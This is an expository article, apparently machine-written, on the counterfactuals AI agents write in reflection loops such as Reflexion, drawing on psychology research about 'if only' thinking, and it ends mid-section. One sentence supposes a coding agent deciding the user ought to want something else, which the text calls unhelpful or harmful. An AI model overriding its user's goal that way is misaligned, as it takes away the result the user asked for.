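# Which counterfactuals AI agents generate when reflecting on their own failures

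## Counterfactuals, reflection loops and the depth of an error

A counterfactual is an imagined alternative to something that happened, as in "if I had read the file first, the test would have passed". The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term in 1947, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Psychologists took it up in the early 1980s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to study how people imagine events going differently. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016), a review of the research since then, reports that people imagine alternatives more often after bad events than after good ones, and that most of them imagine how things could have gone better.

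Many AI agents now do something similar. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools or an environment such as a file system. Its trajectory is the full record of those steps and their results. After a failed attempt, some agents write a short account of what went wrong and read it before they try again. These accounts can contain sentences that begin "I should have". An agent that ends such a sentence by faulting its last command will try something different from one that faults its reading of the task.

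### Parts and kinds

A counterfactual states what changes and what would have followed. People often state only the change. Someone who says "I should have read the file" assumes that reading it would have helped, and it may not have.

Psychologists call a counterfactual upward if it describes a better outcome than the real one, and downward if it describes a worse one ("at least I had a backup"). *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (Huang, Xie and Chen, 2021) also sorts counterfactuals by the kind of change they make. An additive counterfactual adds something that did not happen ("if I had come to the review session, I could have passed"). A subtractive one removes something that did, such as the drink that made someone miss a train. A substitutive one replaces one act with another, such as studying instead of playing video games.

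Whether a counterfactual is controllable will matter more for agents. A controllable counterfactual changes something that the person or agent could do differently on the next attempt. "If the exam had been shorter" is not controllable by the student.

Counterfactuals are similar to causal explanations but not the same. Byrne's example of a causal explanation is "I didn't meet new people because I didn't go to the party", which describes what happened. The matching counterfactual describes what would have happened if the speaker had gone. Byrne reports that people reflecting on a past event offer about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactuals, and the two can focus on different parts of the event. In one experiment, people read about a drunk driver who swerved into a Mr Jones, who was driving home by an unusual route. They named the swerving as the cause, but their "if only" thoughts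 were about the route. Psychologists call a feature like this, which people readily change in imagination, a fault line. An agent's account can also give a cause without a counterfactual. "The test failed because the file was missing" doesn't mention that the agent could have created the file, looked for it elsewhere or asked the user about it.

A prefactual is an imagined alternative about a future attempt, such as "if I read the file first next time, the test will pass". Prefactuals differ from counterfactuals in content as well as tense. Byrne describes a study of people who had just worked on puzzles. Their counterfactuals were about having had more time, which they could not act on, while their prefactuals were about concentrating more.

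### How a reflection loop works

A reflection loop is a set-up in which an agent writes an account of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The historical model is the system that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built from three components and a memory. It runs as follows:

1. The actor, a language model with access to an environment, attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
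2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. The score is often just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model takes the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short text in the first person about what went wrong.
4. The software stores this text in a memory that usually holds between one and three reflections.
5. The actor starts again with the memory in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

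The model's weights never change, so the agent can learn from a failure only through text. In the programming version, the actor also sees its previous code and the test results. The ideal reflection that Shinn and colleagues describe amounts to a complete counterfactual, in which the model infers that one action led to the later mistakes, then states what it should have done instead and what would have followed. Developers still use the design; *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent with the same loop and a memory of three reflections.

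Shinn and colleagues printed in full one run from AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug on desk 1, where a lamp also stood, but it picked up the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that was not there. Its reflection contained the counterfactual "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug", followed by a prefactual about going to desk 1, finding the lamp and only then looking for the mug. The second attempt succeeded, but the agent did not follow its advice about the order. It took the mug first again, then turned on the lamp without leaving the desk. The lamp's location, which the reflection also mentioned, seems to have helped instead. So a success after a reflection is only weak evidence that the agent had named the right alternative.

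The best-known result of 2023 came from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. GPT-4 solved 80 percent of the Python problems with its first submitted answer when working alone and 91 percent inside Reflexion, a record at the time. The Reflexion agent also completed 130 of 134 tasks in AlfWorld. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not helpful.

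### Loops with and without outside feedback

Much depends on how the evaluator detects a failed attempt. In AlfWorld, one version triggered reflection if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and the computer ran them.

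Shinn and colleagues checked what the tests contributed, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent. With reflection but no tests it solved 52 percent, apparently because it could not tell when its code was already right and went on to damage it. With tests but no written reflection it stayed at 60 percent, and with both it reached 68 percent. Eight points is only four problems here, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, but it makes sense that reflection helped when the model had some sign, beyond its own opinion, that it had failed.

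Tests that the model writes for itself are only partly independent of it, since the computer runs them but the model chose the expected answers. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3 percent of the programs that passed their self-written tests were wrong, against 1.4 percent on HumanEval. Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4 on MBPP (77.1 against 80.1 percent). When a wrong program passes its tests, the loop ends and the agent doesn't imagine an alternative.

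In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer without any outside signal. They had GPT-4 answer 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, then review its answers and answer again, for two rounds. Accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after the first round and 89.0 after the second. When they used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. They attribute the gains that Shinn and colleagues reported on reasoning questions to the same use of correct answers.

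That criticism is fair, but it does not fully explain the gains. A loop that stops at every correct answer cannot replace one with a wrong answer, so the score cannot fall. In the HotPotQA experiments, however, plain retries of failed questions solved none of them, while retries with reflections solved some. The reflections apparently did help once the model had been told that its answer was wrong.

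In the unaided setting, the loss of accuracy also depended on how the request was worded. When Huang and colleagues asked a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, to verify whether its answer was correct and explain, its GSM8K score fell by half a point, or one question in 200. The safer reading is that these models gained nothing from reviewing their reasoning unaided. This finding dates from 2023 and covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) makes the opposite claim.

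### Surface errors and deep errors

Two accounts of the same failure can differ in the depth of the error they describe. A surface error lies in one action, such as a mistyped file name. A deep error lies in the plan, the understanding of the task or the aim that produced the action. Depth is separate from timing, since an agent can mistype something in its first step or misunderstand an instruction that arrives near the end. For the same reason, identifying where in a trajectory the failure arose (localization) is different from explaining what went wrong there and why (diagnosis).

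The organisational theorist Chris Argyris made a similar distinction for people at work, between single-loop learning, which changes an action, and double-loop learning, which changes the assumptions or goals behind it. *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris, 1991) illustrates this with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 68 degrees is an example of single-loop learning, because it corrects the temperature without changing the setting. It would be engaging in double-loop learning if it could ask why it is set at 68 and whether another setting would heat the room more economically.

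Single-loop fixes can also hide a deeper problem. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) describes a newspaper whose top managers were competing with one another and hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would help. A year later some errors were gone, but the harder ones remained and the new system hid them. This is one consultant's case, and according to *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education site infed, Argyris and his associates did most of the research on his models of how people reason. The distinction is therefore more useful as vocabulary than as an empirical finding.

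It also needs care when applied to agents. The thermostat in the story reconsiders its goal, but a coding agent's goal comes from the user, and an agent that decided the user ought to want something else would be unhelpful or even harmful. An agent can usefully question its own reading of the goal and whether it is pursuing that goal.

### A constructed example

In this constructed example, a user asks a coding agent for a function that removes duplicate customer records and keeps "the most recent record" for each customer. According to the specification, every record has an update date and records may arrive in any order. The agent takes "most recent" to mean last in the list. It plans to go through the list, overwriting any earlier record for the same customer. It writes tests in which the dates are already in order, and they pass. Finally, it sorts the output alphabetically. The function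 then fails a test that the agent cannot see.

The agent learns only that the test failed. It could name an alternative at any of five levels:

| Level | The alternative | Would the hidden test have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Last edit | "If I had not put the output in alphabetical order..." | No. The test ignores the order of the output. |
| Earlier step | "If I had also tested a list with the dates out of order..." | Only if the agent had written the right expected answer, and its misreading would have produced the wrong one. |
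| Plan | "If I had sorted the records by date before removing duplicates..." | Yes. |
| Reading of the task | "If I had taken 'most recent' to mean the latest update date..." | Yes, given a plan to match. |
| Aim | "If I had aimed to meet the specification and not just to pass my own tests..." | Perhaps. A second look at the text might have exposed the misreading. |

Changing the plan is enough to make this test pass. But an agent that writes down only "sort by date first" has not recorded why, and it may make the same mistake if the next request is for each customer's most recent address. The best level to name here is the agent's reading of the task. Its aim is a deeper level but gives it less to work with. A record of the run would not by itself settle which level to name. The decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose replacement would have turned the failure into a success, might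 be the one where the agent wrote its plan, which would show where the error occurred but not why.

### What makes a counterfactual useful

A counterfactual is useful for later attempts if it is true, the agent can act on it, and it applies to other cases. These three tests summarize conditions that psychologists have proposed for people. In an example from the 2021 review by Huang and colleagues, a trainee in a flight simulator who blames a poor landing on forgetting the flaps has found a real cause and can use it in the next session, unlike a trainee who thinks louder rock music would have improved the landing.

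Truth is the hardest of the three to judge, because nobody observes the alternative. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the standard philosophical account. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when having A with C takes a smaller departure from the facts than having A without C. The alternative about alphabetical order fails this test, because the function would still return the wrong records if the sorting were removed and everything else stayed the same.

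A counterfactual can be true without showing the agent anything it could do differently. In the constructed case, "if the specification had included an example with the dates out of order, I would have read it correctly" may well be true. Argyris watched a team of consultants spend hours reviewing a disappointing project in this way. They said the clients had been arrogant and their own managers unprepared. Argyris grants that such claims may have been partly true but objects that they "aren't useful", because they kept drawing attention away from anything the team could change.

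In a reflection loop, it is easy to overlook whether a lesson carries over to other tasks, because the agent usually retries the task it failed. "Go to desk 1" was true and easy to act on in the AlfWorld run, but it is useless in a room where the lamp is somewhere else. Either a lesson this specific or a general one can raise the score on the second attempt, so a higher score doesn't show which kind the agent learned.

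The deeper alternative is also not always better, because some failures are just slips. Argyris expected organisations to correct most errors whose causes they could fix without questioning their objectives. Suppose the coding agent understood "most recent" correctly but typed the wrong comparison sign in its last edit. It should then name that edit, and if it reconsidered its whole interpretation of the specification, it would risk discarding a correct plan. Something similar happened when GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answers to GSM8K problems. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

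## Which alternatives people imagine, as readers and after their own failures

Much of what psychologists know about the content of counterfactuals comes from experiments in which participants read a short story with a bad ending and complete a sentence that begins "If only". Their answers often agree, even though many different changes would have prevented the ending. But people who have just failed at a task tend to give different answers from people who read about the same failure. An agent in a reflection loop has something in common with both groups, because it reads a written record of its own failure.

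### Fault lines in stories

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) describes a study in which students read about Mr Jones, the driver who took an unusual route home. In the original story, he leaves the office at the regular time but drives along the shore to enjoy the view. He brakes at an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he moves off, and a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car and kills him. Roughly sixty students completed an "If only" sentence on behalf of his family. About as many read a second version, in which he takes his regular route but leaves work early to do some chores.

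When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route in their first answer and 2 changed the time of departure. When the time was unusual, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. In terms Kahneman and Tversky borrowed from cross-country skiing, a "downhill" change removes something surprising from the story, an "uphill" change introduces something unlikely, and a "horizontal" change replaces one arbitrary value with another. People mostly made downhill changes, and nobody made a horizontal one. No student wrote that Mr Jones would have survived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, although he would have.

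People do tend to imagine the exceptional event going differently, but less often than later summaries suggest. Byrne writes that most readers of the early-departure story wish Mr Jones had left at his usual time. In the original counts only about a quarter did, fewer than the 19 who changed his braking at the light or the 18 who removed the teenager. A good reason for the exception weakens the tendency further. Dixon and Byrne (2011) note that if Mr Jones took the scenic route to collect medicine for his sick wife, people's "if only" thoughts no longer focus on the route.

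Readers also prefer to change events that were within someone's control. In a story that Byrne recounts, Steven gets home too late to save his dying wife after several delays, including a traffic jam and a stop for a beer. Readers tend to undo the stop for a beer but not a visit to his elderly parents, though he controlled that too. Their answers therefore seem to depend on what Steven should have done as well as what he could have done.

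The evidence on actions is less direct, because participants were asked about feelings. In one scenario, Lisa moves her shares from company A to company B. Jenny, who has shares in company B, considers moving them to company A but leaves them where they are. Each loses $1,000, and people judge that Lisa feels worse. Psychologists take this to mean that it is easier to imagine undoing an action than to imagine one that never happened. This judgment also depends on the time scale. People who read about college choices that turned out badly expected the student who had acted to feel worse in the short term and the student who had done nothing to feel worse in the long term.

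Recency seems to be the fault line most relevant to a list of commands. In one story, two people each toss a coin, and both win $1,000 if the coins match. Alicia tosses heads, then Laura tosses tails, and they win nothing. A different toss by either player would have won the money, but readers expect Laura to feel more guilt and to receive more of the blame. *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations* (Segura and McCloy, 2003) reports that the effect also appears when the players pick red or black cards, and when the story mentions the second player first, so it depends on the order in which the events happened.

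Outside games, the preference for the last event looks modest. Segura and McCloy wrote a story about a woman who does some everyday tasks, leaves the house and has a car accident. They asked students which task she might wish she had not done. With nine tasks, 26 percent named the last one and no other task got more than 10 percent. With three tasks, 29 percent named the last one, against 19 and 17 percent for the other two, a difference that could easily be chance in a group of 42. Segura and McCloy infer that people need a long list before they perceive everyday events as a sequence. A modest preference may also be easier to detect when there are eight other tasks than when there are two.

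In their second experiment, eight of Maria's nine tasks were chores, and the other was reading a magazine, which she did only for herself. Thirty percent of the students undid reading the magazine, while 9 percent undid cleaning the fridge, the next most common choice. Position still mattered, since 40 percent undid the magazine reading when it came last and 19 percent when it came in the middle.

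People tend to imagine undoing the most recent event when the events don't cause one another, but readers of stories with a causal chain tend to undo the first cause. In Byrne's example of such a chain, Mary is on her way to a sale and has to wait while people cross the road, and the wait puts her in a traffic jam. A failed agent run could look like either kind of sequence. If a misread instruction led to a bad plan and the plan led to a failed test, a person who saw those links might imagine undoing the misreading, while a person who saw only a list of commands might choose the last command.

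However, people treat reasons differently from causes. When a character acted for a reason, readers tended to change the action and not the reason. In one story, Paul does not study and gets poor marks. When readers learn that the library closed early because of a staff shortage, they imagine that there was no shortage. When they learn that Paul went to a party because he wanted to meet some old friends, they imagine that he didn't go, not that he didn't want to see them. This is the closest that the story experiments come to the distinction between surface and deep errors.

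### Why the cause and the counterfactual come apart

People often imagine undoing a different event from the one they consider the cause, as in the drunk-driver experiment, which Byrne credits to Mandel and Lehman. They can also blame someone other than the person whose actions they imagine changing. In another story, Joe fails to pick up his son from school, a neighbour drives the boy home instead, and a drunk driver hits them. People imagine Joe behaving differently, but they assign more blame, responsibility and causality to the drunk driver.

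Byrne's explanation is that people focus on different kinds of cause in causal and counterfactual thinking. In causal explanations, they tend to name a strong cause, one that generally occurs with the outcome, as drunk driving does with crashes. They use counterfactuals to look for a way to prevent the outcome, and removing a condition that merely allowed it is enough. Mr Jones's route did not cause the crash in any ordinary sense, but he would have avoided the crash by taking a different one.

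Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed that few of their students removed the drugged teenager. They explained this with their focus rule, according to which people change some property of whoever they are thinking about. The instructions had asked the students to think about the Jones family. To test the rule, they gave the teenager a name, Tom, and a history in which he quarrelled with his father and grabbed the truck keys from the living room table. Of the participants who answered for Tom's relatives, 68 percent removed him from the scene, most often by imagining that the keys had not been left on the table. Only 28 percent of those who answered for the Jones family removed him. At least part of the gap between cause and counterfactual therefore comes from whose perspective the question asks people to take.

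The two kinds of thought do influence each other. Byrne describes a runner who takes a painkiller, gets tired as a side effect and loses a race. People judged the painkiller to be more of a cause when they knew that another drug would not have tired her than when they knew that it would have. But Mandel (2003) knew of no study showing that people deliberately use counterfactuals to test what caused what, and found some support only for the weaker idea that causal judgements shift with how easily people can mentally undo an event and with the alternatives they happen to think of.

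In *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy*, Moore, Morris and Sim (1998) argue that people who mentally undo an accident tend to focus on human actions, and then recommend changing the employees when changing the technology or the organisation would be better. An investigator who thinks this way can be right that a different action would have prevented the accident and still leave in place the conditions that will cause another.

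### Norms, models and probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky thought that when people imagine alternatives, they undo whatever is easiest to undo. In another of their stories, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights should have left. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before he arrived. 96 percent of the students said that Mr Tees would be more upset, though both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. It is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than 30 minutes earlier, but this doesn't explain what makes one alternative easier to imagine than another.

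Norm theory, which Kahneman and Miller published in 1986, explains the alternatives people imagine by what comes to mind from memory. An unusual event brings to mind the usual event it replaced, so an alternative is already available. A usual event does not bring its exceptions to mind in the same way. The theory fits the case of Mr Jones's route well, but not a study Byrne describes, in which a gambler who usually placed medium bets placed a small one. Readers who knew that a large bet would have turned out better wished he had placed it, although that was also unusual for him. Dixon and Byrne mention a similar answer from research on controllable events, "if only he did not make his usual stop at a bar", which replaces a habit with an exception.

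Byrne herself defends an account based on mental models, in which a person who thinks "if only" keeps two representations in mind, one of what happened and one of the alternative. Working memory is limited, so people construct few alternatives, and they favour those already present in the facts. Lisa used to have shares in company A, so a reader can imagine her still holding them. Jenny's situation never changed, so her story contains no earlier state to return to. Segura and McCloy suggest that readers of the coin-toss story treat the first toss as a fixed starting point. Two heads or two tails would have won the money, but with Alicia's heads fixed, two heads is the only winning outcome left to imagine.

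This account predicts that a fault line will move if the story supplies an alternative somewhere else, and experiments support this prediction. In one version of the coin game, the first player tosses heads, but a technical hitch interrupts the game. After the restart, the first player tosses tails and the second tosses heads. Readers then wish that the first player had tossed heads. Byrne reports similar reversals for all the main fault lines, which is good evidence that none of them is a fixed rule.

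The theory's drawback is that it does not predict which possibilities a reader will represent. Byrne says this depends on the reader's knowledge of the content and context, and acknowledges that there are few computer simulations of the processes yet. The idea of a fixed starting point also fits awkwardly with causal chains, where people change the first event.

Other psychologists explain fault lines with probability. Byrne describes an experiment by Petrocelli and colleagues about a game show with three doors. Behind one door is a person with a trivia question, and a contestant who opens that door and answers correctly wins. Sam opens door 3, but the person is behind door 2. Participants held Sam more responsible, and expected Sam to feel worse, when two things were both likely: that Sam would have chosen door 2, and that Sam would then have won. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply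 them:

strength of "if A, then C" = P(A) × P(C given A)

Suppose Sam hesitated between doors 2 and 3, so that the chance of choosing door 2 was 0.5, and knew the trivia topic well enough to have a 0.8 chance of answering correctly. The strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If Sam's favourite number is 3 and the chance of choosing door 2 was only 0.1, it falls to 0.08. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

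The formula works for Sam but not for Mr Jones. He could easily have arrived three seconds earlier, and if he had, he would almost certainly have survived. Both probabilities are high, so this should be one of the strongest alternatives, but no student mentioned it. Byrne makes a similar point about tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia. Their choice of that resort for that Christmas was the least likely part of their story, but their spontaneous counterfactuals did not change it.

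In sampling models, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them, people first divide the possibilities into a set of options. They then sample from this set, favoring options that seem likely and valuable, and reason about the few they draw. The first step might help explain which alternatives people imagine, because they can't draw "three seconds earlier" if it isn't in the set. But the explanation then depends mostly on how people divide the possibilities, and what determines that remains a key question for these models.

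Models that represent causes explicitly have a different problem, which is that they don't reason backwards from a change to its causes. To evaluate a counterfactual, they change one variable directly, disconnect it from its causes and work out what follows. In a device where either component A or component B is enough to start component C, we can ask whether A would have operated if C had not. Such a model changes only C, so A still operates. Participants in an experiment by Rips said that A would not have operated, presumably because a working A would have started C. They inferred from the change what must have been different before it. An agent would need to reason in the same direction to trace a bad command to the misreading that produced it.

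### When the failure is one's own

These theories are based mostly on studies of people who had nothing at stake. Girotto and other psychologists, mainly in Italy, began to study which alternatives people imagine when they have just failed themselves. *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues, 2007) reports eight studies that compare actors, who went through an event, with readers, who read about it.

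The actors could win a reward by solving a math problem in a short time. They chose between two sealed envelopes, one supposedly containing an easy problem and the other a difficult one. Both contained a problem that was nearly impossible to solve in the time allowed. After failing, the actors wrote down at least one thing that would have made the outcome better. The readers did this for a character who had made the same choice and also failed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Shoulda, Woulda, Coulda…*, a summary for the public, readers tended to write answers such as "If she had picked the other envelope", while actors wrote about features of the problem-solving, such as whether they could use a calculator.

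The readers' alternative changed the choice of envelope, which the player controlled, rather than the rules, which the player did not. It still held no lesson, because the envelopes were sealed and a player could only guess. In the real game, the other envelope would not have helped. The actors' complaint about the calculator was at least probably true.

*Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Pighin, Byrne, Ferrante and colleagues, 2011) reports four further studies, which included observers who watched someone else choose the harder of two tasks and fail. The observers, like the people who attempted the task, thought about other ways of solving it. People who read about the same event thought about the easier task instead. The researchers suggest that experiencing or watching an event engages people's attention more than reading about it does.

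Pighin, Byrne and Tentori (2021), in *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas*, looked for the same contrast in two-player games. Each player chose whether to cooperate without knowing what the other would choose, and the two choices determined how many chocolates each received. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if only one player cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got five. Actors played the games themselves and kept their winnings, though their partner was fictitious. Readers learned about a student called Anna or Luca who had played.

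When the game ended badly, 71 to 76 percent of actors across the three games imagined changing something outside their control, nearly always the other player's choice, while 66 to 92 percent of readers imagined changing the protagonist's own choice. When the game ended well and people were asked how it could have gone worse, both groups most often imagined changing the other player's choice.

The actors had a good reason to imagine changing the other player's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing their own choice would have brought them one chocolate, while changing the other player's would have brought three. Changing the other player's choice would also have helped them more in the other two games. Readers saw the same payoffs and still changed the protagonist's choice, so the payoffs cannot explain the difference between the groups. Receiving chocolates cannot explain it either,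 since readers who received whatever the protagonist won answered like other readers. But the payoffs make it harder to treat the actors' answers as evasive, because the actors named the change that would have helped them most.

People do sometimes imagine having acted differently themselves. Byrne reports that people who have lost a partner or child in a traffic accident, through no fault of the victim, tend to think about what they did ("If only I had not let him go to the store that night") and not about the other driver. Pighin and colleagues acknowledge that people generally change controllable things when they recall episodes from their own lives. In the actor experiments, participants do tasks that last minutes at most, for small prizes, and answer questions immediately afterwards, so the findings may not hold for events that people have thought about for months.

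### Looking back and looking ahead

People who have just failed at a task can still think of things they can control. *Improving the past and the future* (Ferrante, Girotto and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiments in which people who had failed at a task wished they had been given more time but planned to concentrate more. Among those who completed "Things would have been better if...", 43 percent of the thoughts were about something controllable, compared with 78 percent among those who completed "Things will be better for me in the next game if...". Both groups had just failed at the same task, so a lack of ideas cannot explain the lower figure.

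In 2017 psychologists, including members of the same Italian group, published three experiments that tested how general this difference is. They classed strategy and concentration as controllable, and the time limit, task difficulty and the participant's talents as uncontrollable.

In the first experiment, 126 students in Venice had three minutes to find words in a grid of letters. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half that they had done badly and the other half that they had done well. All the students knew that a similar puzzle would follow. Those told they had done badly completed a sentence about how things would have been better or would be better next time. Those told they had done well completed one about how things could have been or could become worse.

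The second experiment replaced the false feedback with real results. Online participants in the United States had 20 seconds to put five people in order of height, using statements such as "Matt is shorter than Paul". The third experiment cut the time to 15 seconds so that most people would fail, and added two instructions. One group had to think of counterfactuals that would help them do better on a similar task, and another had to think of ones that would help someone else do better.

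The table gives the share of participants whose first thought was controllable.

| Task and result | Counterfactual, standard wording | Counterfactual as advice to oneself | Counterfactual as advice to others | Prefactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search, failure | 35% | not tested | not tested | 77% |
| Word search, success | 20% | not tested | not tested | 60% |
| Height puzzle, failure | 9% | not tested | not tested | 61% |
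| Height puzzle, success | 11% | not tested | not tested | 45% |
| Height puzzle with less time, failure | 15% | 72% | 68% | 79% |

The groups were small (29 to 40 people each), but the gap between 15 percent and the other three figures is far too large to be chance. The last row is the most informative. The participants who gave advice were still imagining a different past, but once they knew that the alternative was supposed to be useful, they named controllable things nearly as often as people thinking about the future. So whether people imagine the past or the future seems to matter less than the purpose of the alternative.

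Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate the contrast. The definition of "controllable" was so strict that "If I had slept more" counted as uncontrollable, because nobody could sleep before the next puzzle. Someone preparing for an exam next month could act on that thought. In the height puzzle, only participants in the prefactual condition seem to have been told that another puzzle was coming, which may partly explain why the standard wording produced so few controllable counterfactuals there. In the word search, everyone expected a second puzzle, and 35 percent of the counterfactuals after failure were controllable. A 20-second limit also makes "if I had had more time" a very reasonable diagnosis.

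But the contrast has held up with another task. Stragà, Faiella and colleagues (2022), in *The game would have been better for me if…*, asked 199 children aged 8 to 13 and 86 adults to repeat sequences of squares that lit up on a screen. Among adults who gave a valid answer, 40 percent of counterfactuals and 70 percent of prefactuals were controllable. Among children, the figures were 45 and 85 percent.

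Their more detailed coding shows that most of the controllable thoughts were about paying more attention or making more effort. Only 6 of the 42 adults who gave a valid counterfactual named a different strategy, such as following the squares with a finger, and among the children only 1 in 80 did. Even in the prefactual condition, only 12 of 40 adults named a strategy. "If I had concentrated more" counts as controllable, but it gives a person much less to act on than a specific change of method.

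Stragà and colleagues also set aside what they called restatements, such as "if I had answered all the sequences correctly". These have the grammar of a counterfactual but only repeat that success would have been better than failure. About 15 percent of the children's counterfactuals and 9 percent of the adults' were restatements. Anyone who counts "I should have" sentences in an agent's reflections will need a similar category.

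In a second study, participants used a pen to join numbers and letters in alternating order, a task in which mistakes were easier to notice. Children now produced more counterfactuals about things they could control than adults did, by imagining that they had not made their errors. Adults still focused on what they could not control. The reason is not obvious, since the adults had presumably noticed their mistakes too.

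### Excuses, information and purpose

The six psychologists suggest that many of these counterfactuals save face. "Things would have been better if the allocated time were longer" implies that the speaker is competent and the circumstances were to blame. People are known to use counterfactuals as excuses. Consistent with this, actors in the first two of Pighin and colleagues' games reported less regret about their own choice after a bad outcome than readers expected the protagonist to feel.

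Self-protection, as a general explanation, does not easily account for several results. Observers answer as actors do, although they have no reputation to protect in someone else's puzzle. Participants who believed they had succeeded, and so had no failure to excuse, also named mostly uncontrollable things. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the envelope studies, actors and readers differed even when the actors' decisions gave no grounds for blame. Stragà and colleagues report that the difference also appeared when another person had made the choice for the actor. Girotto and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on motivation.

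Pighin and colleagues propose instead that actors and readers have different information. A story about two envelopes mentions a choice and a failure, so a reader can imagine changing little except the choice. Someone who has struggled with the multiplication knows what the struggle was like and can think of many ways it might have gone better. As support, they cite the 2007 studies, in which people who only simulated a failed attempt imagined changing features of the situation less often than people who had really made one.

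Differences in information convincingly explain why actors and readers imagine different alternatives. They cannot explain why counterfactuals differ from prefactuals, because the people who looked back and the people who looked ahead had been through the same task. The purpose of the request is a more plausible explanation for that difference. Someone who wants to improve the next attempt has to accept the time limit, while someone who only has to say how things could have been better is free to change it. A wish to make excuses might add to the effect, but the effect does not require one.

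The low rates of controllable counterfactuals are a problem for the functional theory, according to which people think counterfactually mainly to manage their behaviour and do better in future. If that were the main purpose, people should not need a reminder to think of something useful. The theory also fits poorly with a finding in Bogani's doctoral thesis that people readily looked up what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even when the information could not help them later.

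Defenders of the theory can answer with its revised form, in which Roese and Epstude distinguish two routes from a counterfactual to later behaviour, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. In the content-specific route, a person acts on the imagined alternative next time. In the content-neutral route, the counterfactual produces emotion and motivation, which affect what the person does next. "If I had had more time" gives a person nothing to act on, but it could still make them try harder. Defenders can also cite a blackjack study, described by Byrne, in which players who expected to play again produced more counterfactuals than those who did not. The example she quotes, "If I'd gotten the 2, I would have beaten the dealer", is about a card the player could not choose.

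This answer protects the theory but makes it harder to test. The 2017 experiments tested the content-specific route, and the researchers concede that it would be very difficult to show that a counterfactual has no general effect on motivation. If "I should have used another strategy" and "I should have had more time" both count as preparation, the theory no longer predicts which of them people will produce.

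Pighin and colleagues offer a more specific reason why imagining changes to things outside one's control can still be useful. A player who wishes the other person had cooperated may be revising an estimate of how often people cooperate, and so may choose differently in the next game. The researchers did not test this, since each participant played only once.

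## What imagined alternatives do to people's later performance

Psychologists usually test whether counterfactuals help by having people struggle with a task, asking them how it could have gone differently, and giving them a second attempt. In some experiments, people who imagined a better outcome worked longer and did better, while in others they studied less and learned less. The result seems to depend largely on whether the imagined change would have removed the real cause of the failure, though few experiments have tested this directly.

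### Two routes to the next attempt

The functional theory (Epstude and Roese, 2008) treats counterfactuals as part of how people pursue goals. *The Role of Relevant Information in Functional Counterfactual Thinking* (Smallman, 2010) describes the theory's content-specific route as a loop with three steps. For example, a student fails an exam and thinks "I should have read the textbook". This thought brings to mind an intention to read the textbook in future, which makes the student more likely to read it before the next exam. The loop ends once the problem is gone. If the student failed for some other reason, reading the textbook won't help.

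In the content-neutral route, feeling bad makes people try harder, whether or not they have found the right reason for their failure. Considering one alternative can also prompt people to look for others. Smallman cites research in which people who had just been thinking counterfactually about something else were more likely to solve the candle problem, which requires fixing a candle to a wall by using a box of tacks as a shelf. In principle, even a false counterfactual could help in these ways.

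Roese and Epstude (2017), in *The functional theory of counterfactual thinking*, maintain that counterfactuals about particular past events are generally beneficial. But they discuss two challenges to the theory: people may not typically imagine alternatives they could use, and the effects on behaviour may be mainly harmful. The low rate of controllable counterfactuals after failure supports the first challenge, but settling the second requires measuring what people do afterwards.

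### From "I should have" to "I will"

Some of the evidence for the content-specific route comes from reaction times. Huang and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Smallman and Roese in which participants read about a minor mishap, such as milk spilled on the floor. They then either read a counterfactual ("I could have been more careful") or judged how often such things happened to them. Next, they answered yes or no to a statement of intention, such as "In the future I will be more careful". They answered faster after reading the counterfactual than after judging frequency.

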